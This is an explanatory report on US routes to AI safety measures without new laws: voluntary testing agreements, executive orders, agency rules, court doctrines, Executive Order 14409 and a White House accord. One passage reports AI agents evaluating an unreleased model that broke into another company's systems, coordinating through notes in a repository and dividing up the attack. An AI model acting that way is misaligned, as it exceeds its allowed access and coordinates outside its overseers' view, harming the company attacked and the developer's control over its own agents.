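# Which AI Safety Goals Can Be Achieved Without New Laws, Treaty Ratification or Mass Public Support

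## The kinds of approval a safety measure may need

AI safety measures are steps that governments and companies take to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, either through misuse, such as building a weapon, or because their makers lose control of them. Some measures take effect as soon as a company agrees or an official signs an order. Others need a vote in a legislature, and the United States can ratify a treaty only if two-thirds of the senators present consent. Officials can often pursue the same goal by several routes, and their choice affects how soon the measure starts, which companies it binds and how easily a later government can undo it. Most leading AI developers are in the United States, where the law clearly distinguishes these routes.

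### Frontier models, safety measures and the agencies involved

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable of its time, and a frontier developer is a company that makes one. Developers train these models by running enormous numbers of calculations on text and other data. The total number of calculations is the model's training compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single arithmetic calculation, such as multiplying two numbers with decimal places. A chip that performs 10^15 (a one followed by 15 zeros) FLOP per second would take about 3,200 years to perform 10^26. A hundred thousand such chips running at full speed would take less than twelve days.

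Lawmakers have used a threshold of 10^26 training operations to decide which models a law covers. California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025) defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 operations to train. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning (further training that adapts an existing model). A fixed threshold is clear to developers, but it can become outdated as more models exceed it. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the first model to do so was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025. If the trend Epoch AI measured continues, there will be around 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. SB 53 therefore directs a state department to recommend each year whether to update the definition.

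The measures under discussion ask very different things of developers:

- Under government testing, officials examine a model for dangerous abilities, often before its release.
- Reporting duties oblige developers to tell the authorities or the public about risks and about incidents that have already happened.
- Export controls on AI chips restrict which foreign buyers can obtain the processors that training requires.
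- A withdrawal order makes a developer take a released model off the market.
- A compute cap sets a legal limit on the training compute of a model or on the computing power a developer may use.
- A pause halts the training or release of models above some level, for a time or until developers meet set conditions.
- International agreements commit several governments to steps such as these, with or without legal force.

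The Department of Commerce does much of the federal government's work on these measures. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs export controls, and the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Bureau of Industry and Security* page gives the bureau's purpose as advancing national security, foreign policy and economic objectives. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of Commerce's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the government's model-testing body. NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives a newer name to a center with the same role. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which is separate from Commerce, enforces laws against unfair competition and unfair or deceptive business practices.

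### Routes into force

Company consent is the quickest route, because the government and a developer can agree on what each will do without a legislature. In 2026, NIST announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI under which CAISI evaluates models before release. But a developer can decline terms it dislikes. When California's legislature passed SB 53, it found that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public.

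An executive order is a president's written instruction to the executive branch. It needs no vote, but it has legal effect only if the president's authority for it comes from the Constitution or from Congress (Richards 2021, *Executive Orders*). A president who wants to direct a private company therefore usually needs a statute that already allows it. A later president can generally revoke the order, and Congress can cancel its legal effect if the underlying power came from Congress.

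Agencies can also act under the authority that existing statutes give them, usually by issuing a regulation. The Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2026) describes the normal sequence. The agency publishes a proposal that cites its legal authority, takes public comments (typically for at least 30 days), considers them, and publishes a final rule that generally takes effect no sooner than 30 days later. A valid rule issued this way binds companies just as a statute does. The agency must follow the same procedure to repeal the rule, so a new president normally cannot revoke it just by signing an order.

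Agencies can issue some rules faster. The comment procedure does not apply to military or foreign affairs functions, and an agency can skip it for good cause, for example where it would be impracticable. *Agencies Continue to Use Good Cause and Other Mechanisms* (2026), by Congress's audit office, GAO, confirms that agencies still do this. Courts can strike down even these rules if they are arbitrary or exceed the agency's statutory power, and the major questions doctrine requires clear authorization from Congress for decisions of vast economic and political significance.

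How far existing authority reaches is disputed. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, has argued that relying on existing authority is the most effective near-term strategy in sectors that agencies already regulate, because officials can respond sooner. In a case study of commercial aviation, it found that the Federal Aviation Administration's powers generally covered AI in aircraft and air traffic control, though with gaps. Finding a suitable statute for a general-purpose model is harder because the model belongs to no single sector.

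A state can also enact a safety measure by statute, which normally needs a majority in each house of the legislature and the governor's signature. SB 53 passed its final vote in the California Senate by 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), and the governor signed it on September 29, 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes it as the first state statute aimed specifically at the safety and transparency of frontier AI. A state can thus bind developers while Congress is deadlocked, but Congress can preempt, or displace, state law.

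A federal statute can create new duties and penalties and give an agency new power to write rules. It stays in force until Congress changes it, unless it sets its own end date or a court strikes it down.

The last route is an Article II treaty, named for the article of the Constitution that governs it. The president submits the text to the Senate, where the Committee on Foreign Relations considers it first. Senators then vote on a resolution of ratification. The Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026) notes that this vote gives the Senate's consent, but the president ratifies the treaty. The House of Representatives does not vote on consent. Presidents also make other kinds of international agreements without this procedure.

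### The votes, and the position in January 2027

A bill needs a simple majority in both the House and the Senate, but in the Senate it is usually harder to reach the vote than to win it. Senate rules give a simple majority no motion to end debate and pass a bill, so opponents can filibuster by prolonging debate or using other delaying tactics. The Congressional Research Service's *Filibusters and Cloture in the Senate* describes the remedy, called cloture. Sixteen senators file a motion to end debate, and three-fifths of all senators, normally 60, must then vote for it. Most bills may need cloture twice, once on the motion to take up the bill and again on the bill itself. According to Brookings, the original 1917 rule required two-thirds of senators voting, and the Senate lowered the threshold to three-fifths for legislation in 1975.

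The bill then goes to the president, who has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto it. If he does nothing while Congress is in session, the bill becomes law without his signature. If he does nothing and Congress adjourns for good before the ten days are up, the bill dies. Congress can override a veto by a two-thirds vote in each chamber. The Congressional Research Service's *Veto Override Procedure in the House and Senate* (2026) explains that the chamber where the bill began votes first, and that if the override fails there, the other chamber never votes.

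The new Congress takes office on January 3, 2027, with Democrats controlling both houses and President Trump, a Republican, able to veto bills. *Democrats Have Secured the Largest House Majority in More Than 30 Years* (Lee, 2026) put the Democrats at 260 of the 435 House seats on December 4, with two races undecided. Both are Louisiana runoffs on December 12 (Skinner, 2026, *Democrats may still win 3 more House seats*). In the Senate, the party will have 56 of 100 votes, counting two independents (Stevenson, *Democrats Have 56 Senate Seats. Is That Enough?*). If every member votes and the Democrats stay united, the votes work out as follows.

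| Step | Votes needed | Democratic votes | Republican votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass a bill in the House | 218 | 260 | 0 |
| End debate on a bill in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Pass a bill in the Senate | 51 | 56 | 0 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 260 | 30 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |
| Consent to a treaty in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

Victories in both Louisiana runoffs would cut the number of House Republicans needed from 30 to 28. Absences also lower the number of votes needed for overrides and treaties, because those thresholds are shares of the members who vote, but cloture still requires 60 votes. Even with 67 senators in favor, the Senate cannot approve a treaty until the president submits it.

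Trump has opposed new limits on American AI companies, though whether he would veto an AI safety bill depends on the bill. He wrote in September 2026 that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, and that the government already has tremendous criminal and regulatory power over the companies, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Several bipartisan bills were then before Congress, but none had enough support to advance. One, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would require large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and would preempt state laws on AI development for three years. Another, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would set up a testing program in the Energy Department. Bills that have not passed when a Congress ends must be reintroduced in the next one, whereas a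 treaty stays before the Senate.

In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) expects the veto to favor light-touch legislation. Congress can override a veto, as it did on the annual defense bill in Trump's first term. The political scientist Sarah Binder told Stevenson that a bill written to win four Republican senators might move far enough from the Democrats' starting position to attract a dozen or more. A dozen would be enough for an override in the Senate, but the House would also need a two-thirds vote. Trump could also let a bill he dislikes become law unsigned, which Lotz (2026), in *The new battle for Congress*, thought possible if his veto threats lose their effect.

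Congressional Democrats will have some powers that need neither Republican votes nor the president's signature, but these powers cannot create rules that developers must follow. Democratic committee chairs will be able to hold hearings and issue subpoenas, and the Senate majority can refuse to confirm the president's nominees, including nominees to lead agencies such as BIS.

### Public support

None of these procedures requires the public to approve a measure, but public support can influence the officials who vote on it or sign it. Lotz notes that vetoes of popular bills could help the Democrats' campaign in 2028, which gives a president some reason to sign. Support also matters after a measure takes effect, because voters can elect a president who revokes an order or a Congress that repeals a statute. Congress can also leave a rule in place but forbid the agency to spend money on enforcing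 it.

### Three questions for every measure

A safety measure can bind a company that refuses to comply if refusal has a legal consequence, such as a fine, the loss of a license or a court order. Bad publicity alone does not make a measure binding.

A safety measure can start without a new vote if it rests on a statute already in force, even though a legislature once voted for that statute. A new statute or an Article II treaty requires a new vote.

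Whether a safety measure survives a change of government depends on what the next government would have to do to end it. That government might need to sign a new order, repeat the rulemaking procedure, or win votes in Congress.

The approval a goal needs can depend on how officials pursue it. Suppose they want a month of government testing before the release of any new frontier model. Of two hypothetical developers, Alder agrees and Birch refuses. A voluntary agreement could cover Alder within days, but Birch could release its model untested, and the next administration could let the agreement lapse. An agency rule could bind both developers without a new vote in Congress, but only if an existing statute gave the agency power over model releases and the courts agreed. A later administration could repeal the rule, but only after another round of notice and comment. A new federal statute would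 settle whether the agency had that power and would outlast the president who signed it. In January 2027, it would also need the support of four Republican senators to reach a final vote, and then either Trump's acquiescence or a two-thirds vote in both houses.

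## How courts decide whether an old law covers a new AI measure

In the example of Alder and Birch, an agency could require testing without a new vote only if an existing statute gave it that power. The agency judges first what its statute allows, but a company or state that the rule harms can ask a federal court to strike it down. The court may have to answer five questions:

- Which statute does the government rely on?
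- Does the best reading of that statute permit the measure?
- Is the matter so large that Congress must have authorized it clearly?
- Did the agency follow the required procedure and explain its decision?
- Does the measure violate a constitutional right, such as freedom of speech?

A measure that fails on any one of these is unlawful, however well it does on the others.

### Reading the statute

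Until 2024, courts had to accept an agency's permissible reading of an ambiguous statute, even if the judges would have read it differently. That rule came from a 1984 precedent known as *Chevron*, which the Supreme Court overruled in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now find the best reading themselves. The dispute was about a fisheries rule, but the decision rests on the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs federal agencies generally and requires courts to decide all relevant questions of law.

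An agency's view can still influence courts, especially if it draws on the agency's expertise, or if the agency adopted it soon after the statute passed and has kept to it since. An agency applying a decades-old statute to AI models for the first time has no such history. *Loper Bright* also left Congress free to give agencies discretion. If a statute plainly required an agency to set safety standards for AI models, the agency would choose the standards, and the court would check that it stayed within its limits and reasoned properly.

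### When Congress must have spoken clearly

The major questions doctrine sets a higher bar for the largest measures. The leading case is the Supreme Court's *West Virginia v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2022). In 2015 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued a plan that would have cut coal's share of US electricity from 38% to 27% by 2030. The agency relied on a section of the Clean Air Act that let it set emission limits using the "best system of emission reduction". It had previously read this to mean cleaner equipment and practices at each plant, whereas the new plan would have moved generation from coal to gas and renewables.

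The Court ruled against the EPA by six votes to three. It held that a power of such economic and political significance needed "clear congressional authorization", and that the word "system" was too vague to supply it. It also noted that the EPA had rarely used the section, that managing the electricity grid was outside the agency's traditional expertise, and that Congress had repeatedly declined to enact a similar program.

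Justice Brett Kavanaugh later sorted the Court's reasoning in such cases into four considerations, in his dissent in the Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026):

- whether officials are using an old, general statute for a power that nobody would have expected when it passed
- how the government has read the statute in the past
- whether the measure fits the agency's mission and expertise
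- whether the words it relies on are oblique or cryptic.

Congress does not have to name the exact power an agency uses, but it can matter whether that power fits the agency's usual work. The Supreme Court blocked a COVID-19 vaccine mandate for 84 million workers because the workplace safety agency had never adopted a public health rule of that kind. But it upheld a mandate for millions of health-care workers, also based on general statutory language, because the health department already set safety conditions for the facilities where they worked. A federal limit on training compute would be closer to the blocked mandate, unless Congress had given some agency the job of regulating AI development.

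### Procedure and free speech

An agency with clear authority can still lose in court over its procedure. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, also warn that ordinary rulemaking may be too slow to keep up with changes in AI.

The First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech, limits Congress as well as agencies, so a new statute would not remove this problem. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect the algorithms that developers use to train and run models, because people write and discuss them. They think courts are less likely to protect a model's weights, the numbers set during training, because weights instruct a machine and people cannot read them.

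Mark and Scher's main precedent is a 1990s case about an encryption program called Snuffle. Its author, Bernstein, needed a government license to publish the program, and a federal district court agreed with him that software could be speech. On appeal, the Ninth Circuit did not extend free speech protection to object code, the version a computer runs. The case does not bind other courts, and Mark and Scher describe the constitutional status of software as unsettled.

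The type of restriction also matters. Courts presume that a prior restraint, in which the government forbids publication in advance, is unconstitutional. Mark and Scher think that a scheme to classify AI research as secret would face this presumption, and that the government could overcome it only by proving a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. They are more optimistic about licensing the release of models if developers get fair procedures, but they conclude that Congress would have to pass a statute to create such a scheme because of the major questions doctrine and other rules of administrative law.

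### The tariff case

*Learning Resources* tested a president's use of the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 statute that presidents mainly use to impose sanctions. To use it, a president must declare a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes wholly or largely from abroad. The president may then, among other things, investigate, regulate, block or prohibit transactions involving property in which a foreign country or national has an interest.

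In 2025 President Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and imposed tariffs on imports from nearly every country. The rate on most Chinese goods reached 145% at one point. The government conceded that a president has no inherent power to impose tariffs in peacetime, so its case depended on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). The statute does not mention tariffs or duties, and the government relied on two of its words, "regulate" and "importation", which are 16 words apart.

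On February 20, 2026, the Court held 6–3 that these words do not authorize tariffs. A tariff is a tax, and the government could not identify any other statute in which a power to regulate included a power to tax. IEEPA also covers exports, which the Constitution forbids Congress to tax, so the government's reading would have made part of the statute unconstitutional. No earlier president had used IEEPA to impose tariffs.

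The six justices in the majority disagreed about the major questions doctrine.

| Justices | Did IEEPA authorize the tariffs? | Position on the major questions doctrine |
|---|---|---|
| Roberts, Gorsuch, Barrett | No | It applies, and Congress did not speak clearly |
| Kagan, Sotomayor, Jackson | No | The ordinary rules of interpretation are enough |
| Kavanaugh, Thomas, Alito | Yes | It should not apply to foreign affairs, and Congress spoke clearly anyway |

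Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the doctrine has no exception for emergency statutes. But only two other justices joined that part of his opinion, and the Congressional Research Service (2026) points out that such parts are not the opinion of the Court. Lower courts must therefore follow the ruling on tariffs but not Roberts's view on emergency statutes.

Justices Gorsuch and Barrett also disagreed about the major questions doctrine. Gorsuch treats it as a rule that protects Congress's power to make law, so the government must show clear authority for any extraordinary power. Barrett treats it as part of reading a statute in context, and would accept less obvious signs that Congress meant to grant the power. Law professor Ronald Levin argues in The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* that her support for the doctrine is now nominal at best, and that the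 doctrine may matter less in future.

That may be true of foreign affairs, where only three justices applied the doctrine. A domestic AI rule could meet more resistance. All six justices who joined the *West Virginia* opinion also sat in the tariff case, and none of them rejected the doctrine for domestic regulation. The three dissenters objected to using it in foreign affairs and thought the tariffs passed the test anyway.

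### What emergency powers still allow

The ruling removed one power from IEEPA and left the rest in place. Justice Kagan counted 99 combinations of the statute's verbs and objects, such as "prohibit" with "transfer", and found that none of the 98 besides the disputed one involved raising revenue. She thought the statute would allow import quotas. On this reading, a president could still use IEEPA to stop an American company from selling AI services to a particular foreign buyer, but not to charge a fee on imported AI chips.

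A separate exception, which may matter more for AI, bars the president from using IEEPA to regulate or prohibit, even indirectly, the import or export of "information or informational materials". When the first Trump administration tried to ban the video app TikTok under IEEPA, federal courts blocked the ban because of this exception. Congress then passed a statute in 2024 aimed at apps under the control of foreign adversaries, and the Supreme Court upheld it (Del Terzo, 2026, *Article I and the Major Questions Doctrine After Learning Resources*). If a court decided that model weights are informational materials, a president could not use IEEPA to stop a developer from sending them abroad.

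Del Terzo expects the tariff ruling to threaten some other uses of IEEPA. He considers the 2023 limits on American investment in Chinese AI and chip companies especially vulnerable, because the president has no independent power over such investments and had not used IEEPA this way before. But he notes that IEEPA is unusually open-ended. More specific statutes, such as ECRA for export controls, give the government a stronger position.

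### What lawyers thought possible in 2024

The most detailed search for usable statutes is the Institute for Law & AI's 2024 paper *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*. The institute asked whether the government could, without Congress, set up a system to track and license AI hardware and the creation and release of frontier models. It concluded that the government could not, but it found statutes that could support parts of such a system. It deliberately included some that were unlikely ever to be used this way.

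| Power | Possible use | Institute's estimate in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | Make developers report on training and tests | In use, and reasonably likely to serve again |
| Export controls | License exports of chips, and perhaps of models | In use for chips, with new uses likely |
| IEEPA | Make cloud companies identify foreign customers | Already invoked for this purpose |
| Conditions on federal funding | Require safety steps from contractors and grant recipients | Reasonably likely |
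| FTC consumer protection powers | Sue over unfair or deceptive practices, and demand information | Somewhat likely for tracking, unlikely for licensing |
| Atomic Energy Act | License models that could produce nuclear weapons data | Somewhat unlikely |
| Communications Act, section 606(c) | Close or seize data centers in an emergency | Unlikely |

These estimates describe how likely the government was to use each power. The institute did not estimate the odds that a measure would survive a lawsuit, because the outcome would depend too much on the measure's details. It also warned that some of the proposals would face serious legal challenges.

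The tariff ruling does not directly defeat the institute's proposals for IEEPA. One would require American developers to complete safety evaluations before selling subscriptions abroad, which is a condition on a foreign transaction, not a tax. The recent rulings have a larger effect on powers that the government has never used or has not used for decades. No president has used section 606(c), which covers certain devices that emit electromagnetic radiation. A court would no longer defer to an official who read "device" to include a data center. The government last used its Defense Production Act power to allocate goods during the Cold War. If it now rationed AI chips to developers that met safety conditions, a court could well see this as the kind of unexpected power that worried the justices in *West Virginia*.

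The institute's answer is compatible with CSET's case for using existing authorities, which concerned sectors that already have a regulator. One of CSET's reasons was that these agencies have expertise in their sectors, and courts also give weight to that expertise when they decide whether a measure fits an agency's mission. CSET also found that agencies lack AI specialists and agreed ways to test whether a system is safe, which are practical problems that no court ruling can solve.

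### An example: compulsory insurance

Suppose a president declares an emergency over foreign hackers who use American AI models. Relying on IEEPA, he orders the Commerce Department to make every AI developer buy liability insurance before it releases a model.

IEEPA covers only transactions in which a foreign country or national has an interest, so an insurance requirement issued under it would not apply to a developer that deals only with Americans. For sales abroad, the government could argue that the requirement is a way to "regulate" exports. The tariff ruling would not settle that argument, because the premiums would go to insurers rather than the Treasury.

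The government would then have to deal with the major questions doctrine, because the order would impose a cost on a whole industry, the Commerce Department does not regulate insurance, and IEEPA does not mention insurance. The government might reply that foreign hacking falls under foreign affairs, where several justices want to give presidents more room. That reply would be weak because the duty would fall mainly on domestic business.

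Even with a suitable statute, the department would have to justify the amount of cover and explain why it treated a student who shares a small model like a company that sells access to a frontier model. The student might also have a stronger free speech claim than the company, particularly if the order applied to publishing training code.

An order this broad would probably fail, but a narrower one might survive. A president can set policies for government purchasing, and courts generally uphold conditions on federal contracts that have a reasonably close connection to economy and efficiency. The Institute for Law & AI thought AI safety conditions would likely meet this lenient standard. A president could therefore require insurance from developers that sell AI to the government, though a developer could avoid this by giving up its federal contracts. To make this harder, the institute suggested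 forbidding contractors to do business with companies that do not comply. It called the idea novel and aggressive but expected courts to uphold it.

### Do these limits matter in practice?

An unlawful order can have large effects before a court stops it. Two toy companies filed *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* to challenge tariffs on April 22, 2025, and the Supreme Court decided it ten months later, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. Lower courts had already ruled against the tariffs, but the government collected more than $200 billion before the tariffs ended. It then had to organize refunds, and the president reimposed some of the tariffs under other statutes. A six-month pause in AI training could end before a case that long was decided.

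Many companies also prefer not to sue the agencies that regulate them. Del Terzo observes that challenging export controls invites unwelcome scrutiny, and that foreign investors under security review have a strong incentive to negotiate. The FTC has benefited from this reluctance in its data security cases, the vast majority of which ended in settlements where companies accepted security measures and outside audits. In several cases, the FTC also got companies to delete models they had built with illegally collected data.

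However, courts can act quickly. The Supreme Court suspended the EPA's coal plan in 2016, before it took effect, and the plan never came into force. Lawsuits also don't always depend on the largest companies, since small businesses and 12 states brought the tariff cases. A rule for all AI developers would give many parties a reason to sue. An order against one company, such as the June 2026 order that took two Claude models off the market, leaves the decision to sue mostly to that company.

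Slow courts and cautious companies therefore help the government most with short-term measures and with developers inclined to cooperate. They help much less against a developer determined to refuse, because the government will usually have to defend its reading of the statute before a judge in order to punish that developer.

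## Government testing of models by agreement with their developers

If a developer agrees to let officials test a model, they don't need a law giving them the power to demand access. The US government has made such agreements since August 2024, and the Trump administration added two broader arrangements in 2026. One is a voluntary review of models before release, under Executive Order 14409. The other is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which six companies promised to check their own models. A developer can refuse any of these without a legal penalty.

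### CAISI's testing agreements

CAISI's first agreements were with Anthropic and OpenAI. It has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. These let CAISI test models before and after release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By that month, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased state-of-the-art models.

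Developers train most public models to refuse dangerous requests, such as requests for help breaking into a company's network. A tester who got only refusals would not learn what the model could do for a user who bypassed the safeguards. Developers therefore often give CAISI versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. Staff from other agencies can join the evaluations and regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security specialists that CAISI convenes. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings.

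If CAISI finds a dangerous ability, it can tell the developer and other agencies. NIST describes the resulting changes as voluntary product improvements, so the developer decides whether to strengthen the safeguards, delay the release or go ahead as planned.

Agreements like these can survive a change of government. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to test their models, and President Trump revoked it on his first day in office in January 2025. The voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI continued in renegotiated form.

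The public learns little from this testing. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the earlier agreements did not provide for public transparency or include every frontier developer. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) describes CAISI as tiny and says that by November 2026 it had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. That raised concerns about its independence, because a testing body under political direction could go easy on a favored company, and outsiders cannot check unpublished results.

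### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on June 2, 2026. Its review process concerns only the ability of AI models to attack computer systems. Officials develop a classified benchmark, a standard set of tests, to measure this ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

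A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building meets that threshold. If so, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these partners together, and early access is meant to help them protect critical infrastructure, such as power grids and hospitals. Because the 30 days come before this limited release, the general public may have to wait longer.

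The length of the review was a compromise. A draft from May allowed the government up to 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. A government that depends on developers' consent has to offer terms they will accept, even if its testers would like more time.

Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorizes a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models, so officials cannot cite the review process as authority to block a release. But the clause does not forbid an agency to use its powers under other laws, and section 5 expressly preserves those powers.

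The order gives developers few guarantees in return. It requires officials to protect confidential information and intellectual property, but it creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court against the government. A developer whose model details leaked would need another legal basis for a claim. The Congressional Research Service warns that storing sensitive details of many models on federal systems could attract attackers. It also points out that the order relies on existing budgets, which leaves it unclear what resources the work will have.

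The order's focus on hacking also leaves a gap. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon, but was poor at hacking, would not meet the order's threshold. CAISI's agreements, by contrast, cover national security risks in general.

### The unpublished framework of August 2026

The order gave agencies 60 days to work out the details with developers. On August 4, officials presented the finished framework at the White House to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies. Those present agreed to it, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026). The administration decided not to publish the framework, and it was still unpublished on September 10, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026).

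What is known comes mainly from people briefed on the meetings. Their accounts, in Nolan and in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), include these points:

- The framework covers closed models, whose developers keep the weights to themselves, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. It does not clearly define either condition.
- It leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download, and nothing in it restricts them after release.
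- Officials want to receive models that are as close to release as possible.
- During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it, and the developer's own employees have limited access.
- Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review.

When officials announced that the tests were ready, they did not explain how they would report results or what metrics they would use (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). It was also unclear which organizations would become trusted partners and whether any foreign government could be one.

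A developer that knew the exact tasks could prepare a model for them, which is a reason to keep the tests secret. That reason does not explain why the administration also withheld the rules on access and eligibility. The order classifies the benchmark and the threshold but not the framework. In Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), a White House official said the administration would not necessarily broadcast something just because it was unclassified.

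Critics of the secrecy disagree about what should replace it. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants enforceable federal rules, argued that a rulebook for public safety cannot work if only technology companies know what it contains. Representative Lori Trahan wants a civilian agency to do the work where people can see and question it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objects to the government's involvement itself and calls the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Federal agencies also face a lawsuit over the secrecy (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*).

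The exclusion of open models has also drawn criticism because, as Nolan points out, it leaves out the Chinese models that worry Washington most, from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. A voluntary American framework could not compel those companies to take part anyway. Officials can download an open model once it is public, but by then everyone else can too. Some American companies that publish open models worry instead that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval.

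A review shortly before release also comes too late to address risks that arise inside the company. In August 2026, OpenAI researchers described how AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They traced the breach to early May, when agents evaluating an unreleased model struggled with their assigned security tasks and began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. The agents then shared partial methods of attack and divided up the work. The framework's limits on employee access could reduce such risks for 30 days, but a developer may have used the model internally for much longer.

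### Proposed repairs to the order

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (October 2026) accepts the order's goals and proposes two changes to how officials pursue them.

The first change concerns the NSA director, who both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it. The federation argues that no outside experts can catch mistakes in this process. It wants the Defense Department to appoint federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as third-party assessors. These centers already have secure facilities and do not depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. The federation concedes that the extra step would take time and resources but considers this manageable.

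This would protect the assessments from commercial pressure better than from political pressure. The centers work under Defense Department contracts, and the NSA is part of that department. An administration that wanted a particular result could still influence the people checking it.

The second change would set a public standard for choosing trusted partners. There are currently no published criteria for who gets early access to the most capable models, so an organization cannot tell why officials rejected it or accepted a competitor. The federation proposes that NIST consult the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), then publish criteria based on the function an organization performs.

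The administration could probably make both changes without a new statute. The changes would make the review more credible for developers that participate, but would not require any developer to participate.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On September 29, 2026, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a short agreement at the White House. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, did not sign.

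Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of control that companies should set up for frontier models:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and companies should also ensure that models do not hack or access systems in unintended ways.
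2. A separate internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The Accord covers more kinds of risk than the 30-day review does, and more of a model's life, because monitoring starts during training. However, the audit reports go to each company's own board, and none of the four layers gives government officials access to a model.

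The Accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The government could not fine a signatory under the Accord for failing to appoint an auditor. The FTC might have a deception case against a company that falsely told customers it had these controls.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, one of the signatories, called the document only "a start", while Trump's AI adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The text is consistent with both views, since it accepts that turning the measures into laws or regulations may eventually make sense.

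### The argument that a voluntary window is enough

A month before Trump signed the executive order, two policy researchers made the case for voluntary testing. Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, proposed that developers give CAISI two or three weeks to test models with materially new capabilities before general release. Their argument has three premises:

- The president cannot force developers to submit their models for vetting.
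- Developers have good reasons to accept testing anyway.
- Advance warning from these tests would let the government prepare the country for new cyber threats.

If all three are true, a voluntary window can do the job without a new statute.

#### Can the president require vetting?

Ball and Frazier think courts would probably reject a review system based on IEEPA or the Communications Act. They consider the Defense Production Act a more plausible basis, but still a poor fit for making a company hand over a model. The Supreme Court's recent decisions on old statutes support their caution.

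The premise is weaker for orders against a single company. In June the administration made Anthropic suspend access to two Claude models, whether or not a court would have upheld the order. A developer that expects similar treatment may agree to testing partly to avoid it. This partly supports Thierer's complaint about licensing, since a company can feel unable to refuse a review that is officially voluntary.

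#### Will developers agree?

Ball and Frazier expect developers to worry about being blamed if they skip federal testing and cyberattacks follow. In their example, a lab releases a model with strong hacking abilities days before the November elections. Political actors could then claim that hackers had used it to undermine local election systems, a claim that would be hard to dismiss. A short test beforehand would make such accusations less likely and could also help developers avoid stricter rules.

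So far the largest developers have behaved much as Ball and Frazier predicted. Five of them had announced agreements with CAISI by May 2026, and the companies at the August meeting accepted the framework. But these companies have valuable reputations and close dealings with the government. A smaller developer trying to catch up has less reputation to protect and would be hurt more by a month's delay. Testing has also become more burdensome since Ball and Frazier wrote, because the review can now last 30 days and limit the work of the developer's own staff.

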